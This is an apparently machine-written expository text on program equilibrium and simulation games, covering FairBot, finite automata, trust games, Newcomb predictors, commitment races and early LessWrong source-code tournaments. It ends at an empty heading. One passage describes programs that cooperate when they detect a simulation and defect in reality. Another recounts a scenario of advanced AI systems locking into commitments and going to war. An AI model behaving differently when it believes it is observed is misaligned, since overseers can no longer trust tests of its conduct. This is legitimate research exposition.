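| Column's actions | Row plays tit for tat throughout | Row plays FairBot in round 3 | Row checks round 2, then plays FairBot in round 3 |
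|---|---|---|---|
| C, C, C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C, C, D | 7 | 5.02 | 5.02 |
| C, D, C | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| C, D, D | 6 | 6.02 | 6 |
| D, D, D | 5 | 5.02 | 5 |

Against the third program, no sequence of actions earns more than 6, so two copies of it are in equilibrium and cooperate in all three rounds. The check has to come before the random clause, because if Row's program sometimes cooperated before checking, the sequence C, D, D would earn 6.02.

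This works because two FairBots are in equilibrium in a single round, and so are two DefectBots. The programs can therefore use the better outcome in the last round as a reward and the worse one as a punishment. Kovarik and colleagues mention that Benoit and Krishna showed in 1985 that some games allow more cooperation when players repeat them a known number of times. The prisoner's dilemma is not one of those games, because it has only one equilibrium, but the program game based on it has several.

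Against the third program, Column gains 1 by defecting in round 2 and loses 1 in round 3, so Column breaks even. Row can make every deviation lower Column's total payoff by using FairBot in the last two rounds and, after any defection, defecting until the end. Column's best deviation in the three-round game then earns 5.02. In a longer game, a player who defects before the last two rounds gains 1 once and loses 1 in each later round. Two such programs cooperate in all 100 rounds of the game above and earn 200 each.

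The programs could also play ε-grounded FairBot in every round and ignore the history. A program that defected would then lose 0.98 in that round. But with ε = 0.01, each round takes about 200 runs, so a game of 100 rounds takes about 20,000 runs, compared with about 400 if the programs simulate only in the last two rounds. In both designs, a program must have no private memory of earlier rounds, because a simulation that received only its code and the history might then act differently from the real program.

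### Machines too small to count the rounds

Economists in the 1980s found another way to restore cooperation, one that does not require reading code. They limited the players to finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, called its size. Each state specifies an action, and the opponent's action determines which state comes next. CooperateBot needs one state, while tit for tat and grim trigger need two.

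The University of Illinois lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* consider automata with at least 2 but fewer than n states in a game of n rounds. Against tit for tat, the only way to earn more than full cooperation does is to cooperate n − 1 times and then defect. This takes n states, because tit for tat cooperates in every round and so always gives the automaton the same input. An automaton with fewer states must be back in an earlier state by the last round, so it cooperates again. Two tit-for-tat machines are therefore in equilibrium.

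Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that cooperation is still possible with much larger machines. His later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, states the bound. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both size limits lie between T^(1/k) and Tᵏ, the game has an equilibrium with payoffs within 1/k of those from full cooperation. With k = 10, the limits can be as high as T¹⁰ states, far more than a machine needs to count the rounds.

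Machines of this size can cooperate because the players make the game hard to follow. As *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes it, they "exhaust" the machine with a pattern of play so complex that following it takes all of the machine's computing power, leaving no states for counting. According to the same paper, such patterns collapse if there is any noise, which makes this kind of cooperation more fragile than cooperation between two tit-for-tat machines that cannot count.

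*Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that long games have equilibria close to every payoff allowed by the folk theorem, even if only one machine's size limit grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds, provided neither limit is below that number. If both limits grow exponentially at a high enough rate, they have no effect. In a game of T rounds, an automaton with 2ᵀ − 1 states can play any strategy, because it can use a different state for every possible sequence of the opponent's earlier actions. That takes 1,023 states for 10 rounds and about 10³⁰ for 100.

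Finite automata cannot play some simple strategies in a long game. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* gives the example of defecting if and only if the opponent has defected more often than cooperated, which requires unlimited counting in an infinite game. *On Play by Means of Computing Machines* (Megiddo and Wigderson, 1986) uses Turing machines instead and shows that an equilibrium can approximate cooperation if the machines have a limited number of states.

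The limit on states has to be much tighter for Turing machines, because they can keep a count on their tapes. A machine that defects in round 1,000,000 only has to store that number, which takes 20 binary digits, instead of using a million states. But a machine with very few states has no room for an arbitrary number of that size, so it cannot identify the last round.

### Machines that pay for their states

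A preference for machines with fewer states makes cooperation harder, whereas a limit on the number of states makes it easier. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied an infinitely repeated game in which players choose machines by average payoff and break ties in favor of the one with fewer states. Even this tie-breaking preference rules out steady mutual cooperation.

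Suppose both players use grim trigger. Both machines always cooperate, so neither ever enters the state in which it defects. Either player can delete that state without changing the payoff. This leaves CooperateBot, and the other player's best reply to CooperateBot is to defect. Tit for tat fails for the same reason. Similarly, players replace FairBot with CooperateBot when running time reduces payoffs.

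Rubinstein requires each machine to remain optimal throughout the game, so a machine can contain only states that it keeps using. In the prisoner's dilemma, the machines then either always defect or take turns, with one cooperating while the other defects. Rubinstein's payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. Players who take turns equally average 1 each, half of what they would get from steady cooperation. Turn-taking machines can still punish a deviation because they already use the states in which they defect.

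### Watching a simulation of the same game

Kovarik and colleagues restore cooperation with a device that takes both players' programs, simulates their game and shows both players the result before they act. This method doesn't limit the machines or let the players read code.

One simulation is not enough to sustain cooperation. If the simulated players have no device of their own, players who see a simulation know that they are real. This is equivalent to a two-round game in which only the second round has payoffs, so backward induction again leads to mutual defection.

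In a recursive joint simulation, the simulated players have a device too, and so do the players inside their simulation. At each level, there is a small probability ε that the device does not run, in which case the players there act without seeing anything. If it does run, they watch all the simulations below them before they act. Only the real players' actions determine the payoffs.

As with chains of ε-grounded programs, the deepest simulation corresponds to round 1 of a repeated game and the real players' actions to the last round, the only round with payoffs. Round k is the last with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ⁻¹. Round k has the same weight in an infinitely repeated game if each round counts 1 − ε times as much as the one before. Any set of strategies therefore has the same average payoffs in both games, so the equilibria are the same.

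The equivalence holds for average payoffs, but individual outcomes can differ. Suppose both players cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even ones. With ε = 0.01, each gets about 1.50 in the infinitely repeated game, but either 2 or 1 with the device, depending on how many simulations it runs.

Each simulation contains both players, so the players see the whole history, whereas the original ε-grounded programs see only the opponent's last action. The players can therefore use grim trigger. The calculation resembles the one for the three pirates. A player who defects after seeing only cooperation is real with probability ε, in which case it gains 1. Otherwise it is simulated, and the punishment for its defection lowers the real payoff from 2 to 1. The expected change is 2ε − 1, a loss of 0.98 when ε = 0.01.

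Grim trigger can also enforce unfair agreements. In an example from Kovarik and colleagues, one player cooperates while the other defects whenever the number of simulations they have seen is divisible by 10. With ε = 0.01 and the standard payoffs, the first player averages about 1.79 and the second about 2.10.

The calculation for a single player assumes that a player who has seen some number of simulations is real with probability ε. Philosophers disagree about how to assign such probabilities when someone might be in the same situation several times without remembering it. Kovarik and colleagues show that most of their methods agree here, because each player knows how many simulations lie below it before choosing an action, and that number is different at every level. The player's beliefs about how many levels lie above it are the same as a repeated-game player's beliefs about how many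 rounds remain.

### If players can tell whether they are simulated

The equivalence fails if the players can recognise a simulation, because a program could then cooperate in every simulation and defect in reality, as it could against ε-grounded FairBot. The simulations would no longer give any information about real behaviour, and both players would defect.

Cooperation can survive even if players have an unreliable sign that they are real, one that appears more often in reality than in simulations. When a player sees the sign, defecting gains 1 if the player is real and loses 1 if not, so defecting is worthwhile only if the player is more likely to be real than simulated. With ε = 0.01, the sign must be more than 99 times as likely in reality as in a simulation. A sign that never appears in a simulation always meets this condition, however rarely it appears in reality.

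Kovarik and colleagues describe a case where it is easy to hide from a program whether it is being simulated. Alice and Bob each want to give more to a charity if the other does, and they authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Each submits a program that reads a list of earlier donations and outputs an amount. Cecile runs the recursive simulation and pays out the final amounts. If her computer is secure, the programs receive only a list of numbers and cannot tell which run is real. If the programs instead had to send the money from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would need a convincing copy of the banks' systems for every simulation.

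A fixed limit on the number of simulations also reveals which players are real. Suppose the device runs with probability 0.8 at each level but never produces more than three simulations. The real players see three simulations 51.2% of the time. They then know that they are real, so they defect, and by backward induction the players at every lower level defect too. The probability of another simulation can vary with depth, but the players must not know at any depth that they are real.

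### What code adds to a record of past moves

If a repeated game is likely enough to continue, the players can cooperate without reading code. Suppose it continues with probability c after each round, and the opponent uses grim trigger. Cooperating earns 2 in every round, while defecting earns 3 once and 1 in each round after that. Cooperation is at least as good if

2/(1 − c) ≥ 3 + c/(1 − c), which gives c ≥ ½.

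If c is below ½, or if the players know when the game will end, the record alone cannot support full cooperation, but ε-grounded FairBot can.

An opponent can also use a program's code to find out what it would do in situations that have not arisen. A program that cooperates for 99 rounds and then defects has only cooperated until round 100. An opponent with its code can run it in round 1 on an invented history of 99 cooperative rounds and see that it defects next.

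In Rubinstein's model, a player can delete an unused punishment because the opponent sees only actions, which stay the same. A CliqueBot opponent would defect after any deletion, because the program's text would have changed. Two CliqueBots could therefore keep cooperating even if each line of code slightly reduced a player's payoff. FairBot does not protect unused punishments in this way, since it also cooperates with CooperateBot, which never punishes.

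Reading each other's code can remove uncertainty that helps players cooperate. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) explains the cooperation that experimenters observe in games of known length by supposing that players are unsure about each other's options, motives or behaviour. For example, a player might cooperate early on because the opponent might always play tit for tat. If both players can read and understand each other's programs, they lose this reason to cooperate and need programs that respond to code instead.

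A player who has an opponent's code may still be unable to find the best reply to it. Megiddo and Wigderson showed that a Turing machine can easily compute a best response to another in a game with a known number of rounds. But according to *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, some Turing machines in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with discounting have no best response that any Turing machine can play. A player facing one of these machines can still use tit for tat, which requires knowing only the opponent's last move.

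Players may have partial information about an opponent's code, such as which company built the program. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it faces. The model reduces to the base game if these probabilities never depend on the actual opponent, and to the usual program game if they always identify the opponent exactly. In their experiments with the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, more information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in simulated populations where programs that earned more became more common. A record of past moves is also partial information, but Duclaux and colleagues did not measure how much of the code it could replace.

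## Games in which one program moves first

A program can safely simulate others if the programs do not depend on each other in a circle. This means that a chart with an arrow from each program to every program it may run has no loops. A chain of simulations follows the arrows, so it can never return to an earlier program, and with a finite number n of programs it has at most n runs. Every program therefore halts, provided that each one starts finitely many simulations and halts once they have ended.

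A programming language arranged in layers guarantees a chart without loops. The time steps of Cooper and colleagues also guarantee one if the chart has a separate entry for each program at each time step. Programs can sometimes halt despite a loop, as two copies of FairBot-k do when they run each other, but without a loop they need no limit, random stop or proof to halt.

### Using the order of moves

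In some games, the order of moves removes the loop. Suppose Row moves first in the prisoner's dilemma, and Column's program receives Row's action as well as Row's code. Row submits a program that looks ahead:

```
run Column's program on "cooperate" and on "defect"
play the action that gives Row the higher payoff
```

Suppose Column submits a program that copies Row's action. Only Row's program runs the other player's program. It finds that cooperating earns Row 2 and defecting earns Row 1, so both players cooperate. If Column instead submits a program that always defects, Row's program defects too, and Column gets 1. As long as the programs use no random numbers, Column cannot get more than 2.

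The loop returns if Column also wants to respond to Row's program and not just to Row's action. Column would like to defect against a program that cooperates whatever it reads, for example. If Column's program investigates by running Row's program on Column's own code, Row's program runs Column's program again, and neither halts. Column can avoid this by changing the input:

```
if Row defected: defect
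otherwise: run Row's program on DefectBot's code
    if it cooperates: defect
    otherwise: cooperate
```

Row's program and Column's program still run each other, but the chain of simulations now ends at DefectBot, which doesn't run other programs. Column earns 3 against CooperateBot and 2 against the program that looks ahead. Row would get 0 by switching to CooperateBot, so Row has a reason to keep looking ahead.

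### A trust game

When the players' roles differ, the natural direction of simulation can be the reverse of the order in which they act. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a sender starts with 3 units and can keep them or send them. If sent, the amount doubles, and the receiver can be greedy and keep all 6 units or be fair and return 4.

| | Receiver is greedy | Receiver is fair |
|---|---|---|
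| **Sender keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Sender sends** | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

The sender acts first and is the one that needs to predict the other's choice. The receiver can submit a program that always returns "fair" without running any other program, and the sender can submit one that simulates the receiver's program and sends only if the result is "fair".

One simulation is not enough. Suppose the receiver's program is greedy with probability q, with a new random draw in each run. The sender sends with probability 1 − q, and the receiver then averages 2(1 − q) + 6q, so the receiver's payoff is

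(1 − q)(2 + 4q) = 2 + 2q − 4q².

The receiver does best at q = ¼, where it gets 2.25 instead of the 2 it would get by always being fair. The sender then gets 3, the same as if it had kept the money.

Now suppose the sender runs the receiver's program twice, with independent random numbers, and sends only if both results are fair. The receiver's payoff becomes

(1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³,

which is never above 2, because 6q² is at least 4q³ whenever q is a probability.

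| Probability of greed | Receiver's payoff, one simulation | Receiver's payoff, two simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.16 | 1.94 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The always-fair receiver and the sender who checks twice are therefore in equilibrium, with payoffs of 4 and 2. The second run cannot restart the regress, because the receiver's program never runs the sender's.

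Uncorrelated ε-grounded programs cannot achieve this outcome. They detect greed at most as often as it occurs, which is no better than the single simulation above. The unequal arrangement works because only the receiver has an incentive to deviate, so only the sender has to check.

### Paying to simulate

The sender in this equilibrium gains nothing by running the checks, since the receiver is always fair. If each simulation reduced the sender's payoff even slightly, the sender would do better to send without checking, and the receiver would then do better to be greedy. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study this problem in games where one player can give up some payoff to learn the other's action and then plays a best reply to it.

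In their main example, Alice can hand her savings of $100,000 to an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Alice loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Alice can also walk out, in which case neither gains or loses anything. Without simulation, she walks out in every equilibrium.

Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to have a programmer simulate the assistant. She cannot simulate every time in equilibrium, because Bobble would then always cooperate and she could save the fee. She also cannot always trust Bobble blindly, because Bobble would then defect. In the equilibrium with simulation, both randomise:

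- Bobble defects with probability 7%. Simulation saves Alice $100,000 whenever Bobble defects, so it is worth 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000 on average, exactly what it costs.
- Alice trusts blindly with probability 1/6 and simulates with probability 5/6. Defecting then earns Bobble $150,000/6 = $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating.

Alice averages $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, so both do better than if Alice walked out.

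A lower fee makes Bobble defect less often. It doesn't make Alice simulate more often, because her probabilities have to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on the fee. At a fee of $1,000, Bobble defects 1% of the time and Alice averages $23,750. If the fee is above $20,000, Alice never simulates.

The bad equilibrium also remains at any positive fee. If Alice expects Bobble to defect, she walks out without paying, because a player who already knows what the other will do has no reason to pay to find out.

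### When simulation helps and when it hurts

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation for a low fee can help both players whenever a lack of trust is the only obstacle. The theorem applies if letting the second player publicly commit to an action before the first player chooses would always leave both better off than any equilibrium of the original game. If the fee is then low enough, the game with simulation has an equilibrium that is also better for both. The theorem excludes some games with tied payoffs. For games in general, there is probably no efficient way to decide whether simulation helps.

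In a zero-sum game, simulation can only help the simulator. If one player wins by guessing the other's number, for example, the other player would prefer simulation to be too expensive to use. But simulation can also hurt the player who has it:

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

L is better for Column whatever Row does, so without simulation Row plays D and gets 2. If Column knows that Row will simulate, Column can play R. Row's best reply is then U, which gives Row 1 and Column 2. Free simulation adds this second equilibrium, and if someone pays Row to simulate, the original one disappears, so Row would be better off unable to simulate.

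Simulation can also leave both players worse off. Suppose two players can start a business that earns each 100, after which the second protects their own share with a four-letter password. Guessing the password is hopeless because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess leads to prison. But if the first player can simulate the second's choice of password, the first can steal the money. The second player foresees this and refuses to start the business. In another game, both players prefer a fee for simulating that is neither zero nor prohibitive, because one would opt out if simulation never happened and the other would opt out if it always did.

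These results assume that Alice simulates the same program she will later deal with, and that this program cannot tell whether it is being simulated. Outside a program game, Bobble could give her false source code or change the code afterwards.

### Randomness that the simulator cannot predict

The simulation that Alice buys predicts the assistant's exact action, including the results of any random draws. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where she learns only the probabilities. The second player can then protect the password by choosing it at random, which allows some cooperation that exact prediction would prevent. But learning only the probabilities removes the benefit of simulation in the basic trust game.

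In one version, Alice can trust Bob's robot or walk out. If she trusts it, cooperation earns each of them $20,000, while defection transfers $100,000 from her to Bob. Simulation costs $2,000.

1. If Bob's robot always cooperates, he can replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time. Alice still gains on average by trusting it, so she does.
2. Bob can continue down to 5/6, or about 83.3%, where trusting earns Alice exactly zero on average. By the time she knows the probability, she has already paid the fee, so the fee does not affect her choice.
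3. Simulation now earns Alice nothing and costs $2,000, so she does not buy it. Without it, Bob's robot defects and Alice walks out.

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove a general form of this result for games in which the second player sees the first player's action before choosing their own. The argument depends on Alice always playing a best reply to what she learns. In the trust game of Cooper and colleagues, a sender who played this way and knew the probability of greed would send whenever it was at most ¼. The receiver would therefore be greedy exactly a quarter of the time, and each would get 3. The program that requires two fair results earns the sender 4, because it sometimes refuses a deal worth accepting. A player can commit to such refusals in advance by submitting a program, but Alice cannot, because she decides after she has looked.

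Alice does better if she can also trust the robot partially. Suppose partial trust earns both players $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and costs Alice $25,000, which goes to Bob, if it defects. Full trust is her best option only if the robot cooperates at least 75/85 (about 88%) of the time. Below that rate she switches to partial trust, which is much worse for Bob, so he has a reason not to make the robot cooperate less often. At that rate, full trust earns Alice about $5,900 on average, enough to cover the fee.

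In equilibrium, Bob submits the 88% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust. They earn about $3,400 and $17,200 on average. Simulation of this kind can also help in games where the players need to coordinate as well as trust each other.

### A stronger program that does worse

In the games above, a player can lose because it is able to simulate. Greater computing power can be a disadvantage in the same way in "agent simulates predictor", a variant of Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers an agent two boxes. One visibly contains $1,000. The other is closed, and contains $1,000,000 if the predictor has predicted that the agent will take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take the closed box alone or both boxes.

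Here the predictor is a program with little computing power, and the agent is a program with enough to run the predictor. The agent can work out what is in the closed box before choosing. Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. The predictor cannot run the agent, but it can use this short argument to work out that the agent will take both. It therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

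*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a forum post, presents a formal version of Newcomb's problem that it credits to Vladimir Slepnev. The predictor searches for proofs of limited length in set theory, a stronger system than Peano Arithmetic. The agent searches all proofs in Peano Arithmetic for one showing that a particular choice leads to $1,001,000. If there is none, it repeats the search for $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It makes the choice given by the first proof it finds.

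1. The predictor's search is finite, so Peano Arithmetic can reproduce it and prove whether the closed box is full.
2. If the box is full, the agent finds a proof that taking both leads to $1,001,000, and takes both.
3. If the box is empty, the agent finds a proof that taking both leads to $1,000, and again takes both.
4. Set theory has a short proof of all this, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

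The outcome changes if the two programs swap methods, so that the agent has the limited search in set theory and the predictor has the unlimited search in Peano Arithmetic. The agent can no longer run the predictor, but set theory proves that Peano Arithmetic is sound, and hence that the prediction will be correct. The agent therefore finds a proof that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, and takes one box. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* obtains both results with two oracles of different strength in place of the limited and unlimited searches, an idea it credits to Jessica Taylor. This shows that the problem does not depend on running time.

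A commenter on the original post points out that the stronger agent's formal system does not establish that the predictor's is consistent, so one could argue that the agent is right to take both boxes. The commenter still finds the result worrying, because the agent proves that taking one box would lead to $0 and finds no proof that it would lead to $1,000,000. The agent never takes one box, so the statement about $0 describes only what happens given a prediction that the agent's own reasoning brought about.

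Another proposal is for the predictor, like proof-based FairBot, to fill the box only if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. This doesn't help by itself, since the agent can still reproduce the proof search and take both boxes.

A third answer is to choose the rule before learning the prediction. This solves the problem for a player who submits a program, because a program that takes one box without running anything is easy to predict and earns $1,000,000. The harm came from a rule that uses the predictor's result to choose the best action after the prediction has been made. Extra computing power did no harm by itself, since a stronger program could run the predictor and ignore the result.

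### The race to commit

If both players understand this, each may try to settle on an action before learning about the other. Kokotajlo (2019) describes the danger in *The "Commitment Races" problem* using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight. Suppose each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. One program always goes straight, and the other simulates its opponent and plays the best reply.

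| | Column always goes straight | Column simulates and replies |
|---|---|---|
| **Row always goes straight** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Row simulates and replies** | 1, 4 | neither halts |

The program that simulates less wins 4 to 1. If both players reason this way, they crash, so deciding whether to simulate is itself a game of Chicken.

Kokotajlo considers agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. They give in to credible threats and make threats when they expect the other side to give in. An agent loses the race to commit if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, whichever of them was built earlier. Being first therefore depends on what an agent knows when it commits, not on clock time. The agents would gain collectively by learning more before they commit, but each gains individually by committing sooner.

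Kokotajlo gives an example of a disaster in which two advanced AI systems each commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them. Their definitions of a fair bargain differ slightly, so each later treats the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they end up at war. Kokotajlo answers the objection that capable systems would see this coming by saying that the race pushes them to commit before they have thought it through. He answers the objection that damaging fights are rare among people by saying that programs can bind themselves more easily than people can, by changing their code, and may have less reason to care about their reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is large.

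A 2025 reply, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, originally argued that resisting such pressure is easy because an agent can refuse to simulate the other until after committing. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and weakened the claim. The revised version assumes that both sides race and make slightly overlapping demands, and argues that the proposed solution can keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster. As the table shows, refusing to look protects a player from being pushed into swerving, but does not prevent a crash with another player who also refuses.

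A program can also run its opponent's code without giving in to it. One example is ε-grounded FairBot with "swerve" in place of "cooperate", which usually copies its opponent. Two of these programs always swerve and get 3 each. With ε = 0.01, a program that always goes straight gets only 0.04 against it, so a player who expects to meet the copying program gains nothing by committing first to going straight. However, the copying program gets only 0.01 in that match, where the best reply would have got 1. Copying removes the incentive to commit early only if the other player takes it into account before committing.

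## Tournaments and experiments with language models

Theorems about program games can assume that programs work as intended and have all the time they need to run. Tournament entrants have little time to write their programs, which must also run within a time limit. In 2013 Alex Mennen organised what he believed to be the first prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs could read each other's source code. Members of the forum LessWrong entered 21 programs.

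### Visible source code in 2013

Mennen chose Scheme, a language in which a program can easily parse or run another program's code. Each program played one game with the standard payoffs against each of the other 20. It received its opponent's source code but not its own, so a program that passed its own code to a simulated opponent had to be a quine. Each program had ten seconds to answer.

If a program gave no answer, the rules counted it as cooperating when calculating its own payoff and as defecting when calculating its opponent's. StallBot would get 2 points against CooperateBot, which would get 0, and 0 points against DefectBot, which would get 1. In both cases StallBot would have earned one more point by defecting. Two naive FairBots would both stall and get 0 each, while two DefectBots would get 1 each. A program also couldn't gain points by making its opponent stall, because a stalled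 opponent counted as a defector.

Mennen's example of a valid entry ran the opponent on CooperateBot's code and copied the answer. This program is FairBot-1, the simplest depth-limited program that still looks at its opponent.

Mennen reported in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) that the three highest scorers ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. But each pair of programs had played only once, and chance had a large effect on the scores. Three entrants had submitted identical CooperateBots, which scored 24, 26 and 28. A commenter then ran the tournament another 100 times. The table shows the seven programs with the highest average scores, followed by the CooperateBots.

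| Entrant | How the program played | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | cooperated with CooperateBots, defected against the rest | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | copied a simulation if the opponent passed a further check | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | defected 80% of the time at random | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | copied a simulation unless it noticed altered code | 34 | 34.37 |
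| So8res | simulated, with many special cases | 33 | 32.93 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | tossed a coin | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | tossed a coin | 38 | 32.03 |
| three CooperateBots | always cooperated | 24, 26, 28 | about 26.1 |

If every program had cooperated, each would have scored 40. None averaged that much.

### Why defection paid

Selbram's program was designed to cooperate with suitable opponents, but it defected in all 20 of its original games. If it also defected in every rerun game, it earned 1 point per game and 2 more for each opponent that cooperated. Its average score of 36.15 would then mean about 8 of its 20 opponents cooperated. CooperateBot earned 2 points for each opponent that cooperated and none for each that defected, so about 13 cooperated with it.

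Cooperating therefore led about five more opponents to cooperate, which gained 10 points, but it also lost one point in each of the 20 games. To break even, a cooperator would have had to get ten opponents to cooperate who would otherwise have defected.

The random programs also did well because they often defected and few opponents punished them for it. Average scores rose with the frequency of defection, from about 26 for programs that never defected to 32 for the coin tossers, 35 for Sy's program and 36 for selbram's. Randomness gave them no advantage against programs that copy a simulation, because such programs reward steady cooperation.

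Many of the other programs did not respond sensibly to their opponents. One commenter found that all but two of the entries that had cooperated with selbram's program would always have cooperated with a plain DefectBot. One of the entries that would have done so searched the opponent's code for the words "quine", "eval" and "thread", and cooperated if it found none of them. The results show how to score well against this group of entries, but they are little evidence of which prediction method works best among competent programs.

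### How the simulating programs fared

Before the deadline, entrants had publicly discussed a program called MimicBot, which has the same design as the ε-grounded FairBot that Oesterheld published five years later. Selbram's program was a MimicBot that also checked whether the opponent could reproduce its own code properly, as a sign that the opponent simulated others meaningfully. Selbram had expected many more MimicBots and much more mutual cooperation.

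Several simulating programs also ran the opponent in a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest, and defected if the simulation exceeded a time limit.

Unless it was facing CooperateBot, Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent without a timer that ran it twice would exceed the ten-second limit. HonoreDB's program timed out this way because it ran its opponent twice on a disguised DefectBot before deciding whether to copy that opponent. Quinn explained that an opponent that ran the program twice would probably defect anyway, in which case making it time out would lower its score from 1 to 0 and leave Quinn's unchanged. Lowering an opponent's score is pointless for a player who cares only about their own payoff, but it helps in a contest that ranks the players. The delay could also backfire by stopping an opponent that would have cooperated.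 HonoreDB's program cooperated with selbram's, which defected, so it might have cooperated with Quinn's too if it had finished in time.

Quinn's program also showed that a test against a third program can reveal little. Cooperating with CooperateBots lost it one point in each of three games but let it pass the test in Mennen's example. Any entry that relied on that test cooperated with Quinn's program and got 0.

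Some entrants had planned to limit the depth of simulation by counting down the levels, which meant giving the simulated opponent a slightly different version of their own program. BloodyShrimp's program exploited this difference by recording the size of its opponent's code and defecting if the size changed from one level to the next.

Programming errors also affected scores. Nshepperd's program used its own version of the Scheme command that runs code, which did not accept an optional input that other entrants used. As a result, the program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran another program, and its average score was 26.55. A proof that a simulating program halts assumes that a simulated opponent behaves exactly like the real one, which is hard to achieve in a full programming language.

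### A repeated game without source code in 2014

Another member of LessWrong ran a second tournament in 2014. This time the programs played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds, with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. They could run each other on any history of play and see the result, but they could not read each other's code. A program could therefore simulate what its opponent would do in round 100 before round 1 began.

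The organiser chose the language Haskell, which makes it easy to restrict what a program can do. Each program had five seconds per round. According to one participant, a program that ran out of time counted as defecting.

Eleven programs took part, two of them from the same person by mistake. Each played every other, the organiser removed the lower-scoring half, and the rest played again until one program was left or the survivors tied. The organiser repeated this 1,000 times:

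- In 963 runs, CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot cooperated with each other throughout the final and tied.
- In 32 runs, a program called TatForTit won alone.
- In the other 5 runs, CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied.

The three most successful programs all used simulation to find out whether the opponent would punish a defection, and defected only if it would not. CheeseBot did this by simulating later rounds from an invented history in which it had just defected.

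### The round number as a countdown

A simple way to avoid the regress is to simulate only later rounds. If both programs do this, every simulation moves at least one round closer to round 100, where there is nothing left to simulate, so the chain must end, as it does when programs are arranged in layers. MirrorBot, one of the organiser's sample programs, ran its opponent in the same round instead and timed out against a copy of itself.

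After the tournament, one of the participants described a short strategy of this kind:

```
if either player has ever defected: defect
in round 98: run the opponent in rounds 99 and 100,
    on a history in which both players always cooperated
    if it defects in either round or does not finish in time: defect
otherwise: cooperate
```

Two copies cooperate in all 100 rounds and earn 300 each. In round 98, each copy simulates the other's play in rounds 99 and 100. The program runs no simulations in those two rounds, so both copies halt. The table shows the most an opponent can earn without using random numbers.

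| Opponent's first defection after mutual cooperation | Opponent's highest total |
|---|---|
| never | 300 |
| round 97 | 296 |
| round 98, but it would have cooperated in rounds 99 and 100 | 298 |
| round 99 or 100 | 293 |

In the last case, the program discovers in round 98 that the opponent plans to defect, and it defects from then on. The opponent earns 3 in each of the first 97 rounds, 0 in round 98, and 1 in each of the last two, for a total of 293. Defecting in round 98 as well would raise its total to 294, which is still less than 300.

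This strategy solves the last-round problem by punishing a defection before it happens. It doesn't need source code or a random stop, but both players must know which round is last. The simulated opponent must also be unable to tell an invented history from a real one.

### Time limits inside time limits

Some entrants used the regress to identify what kind of opponent they faced. TwoFacedTit ran its opponent against MirrorBot, which simulates whatever it plays. If this produced no answer within 10 milliseconds, TwoFacedTit treated the opponent as a simulator and cooperated. Otherwise it played tit for tat and defected in the last round. DavidMonRoBot ran a similar test and kept its own simulations short so that opponents that simulated it would not run out of time.

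Time limits caused a problem when one program with a timer ran another. While testing an early version of the tournament software, a participant wrote TrollBot, which was meant to cooperate whenever a simulation ran out of time. Its simulation of SmarterMirrorBot, one of the sample programs, should have run out of time. Instead, TrollBot defected in all 100 rounds while SmarterMirrorBot cooperated, and won by 500 points to 0. Each timer interrupted a computation by sending an error signal, but it also caught every error signal, so an inner timer could catch one meant for an outer timer. A commenter proposed a fix but warned that the outcome could still depend on which of two signals arrived first. In theory, a limit on the number of steps gives the same result every time, while the effect of a limit in seconds depends on the machine.

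### What simulation added to tit for tat

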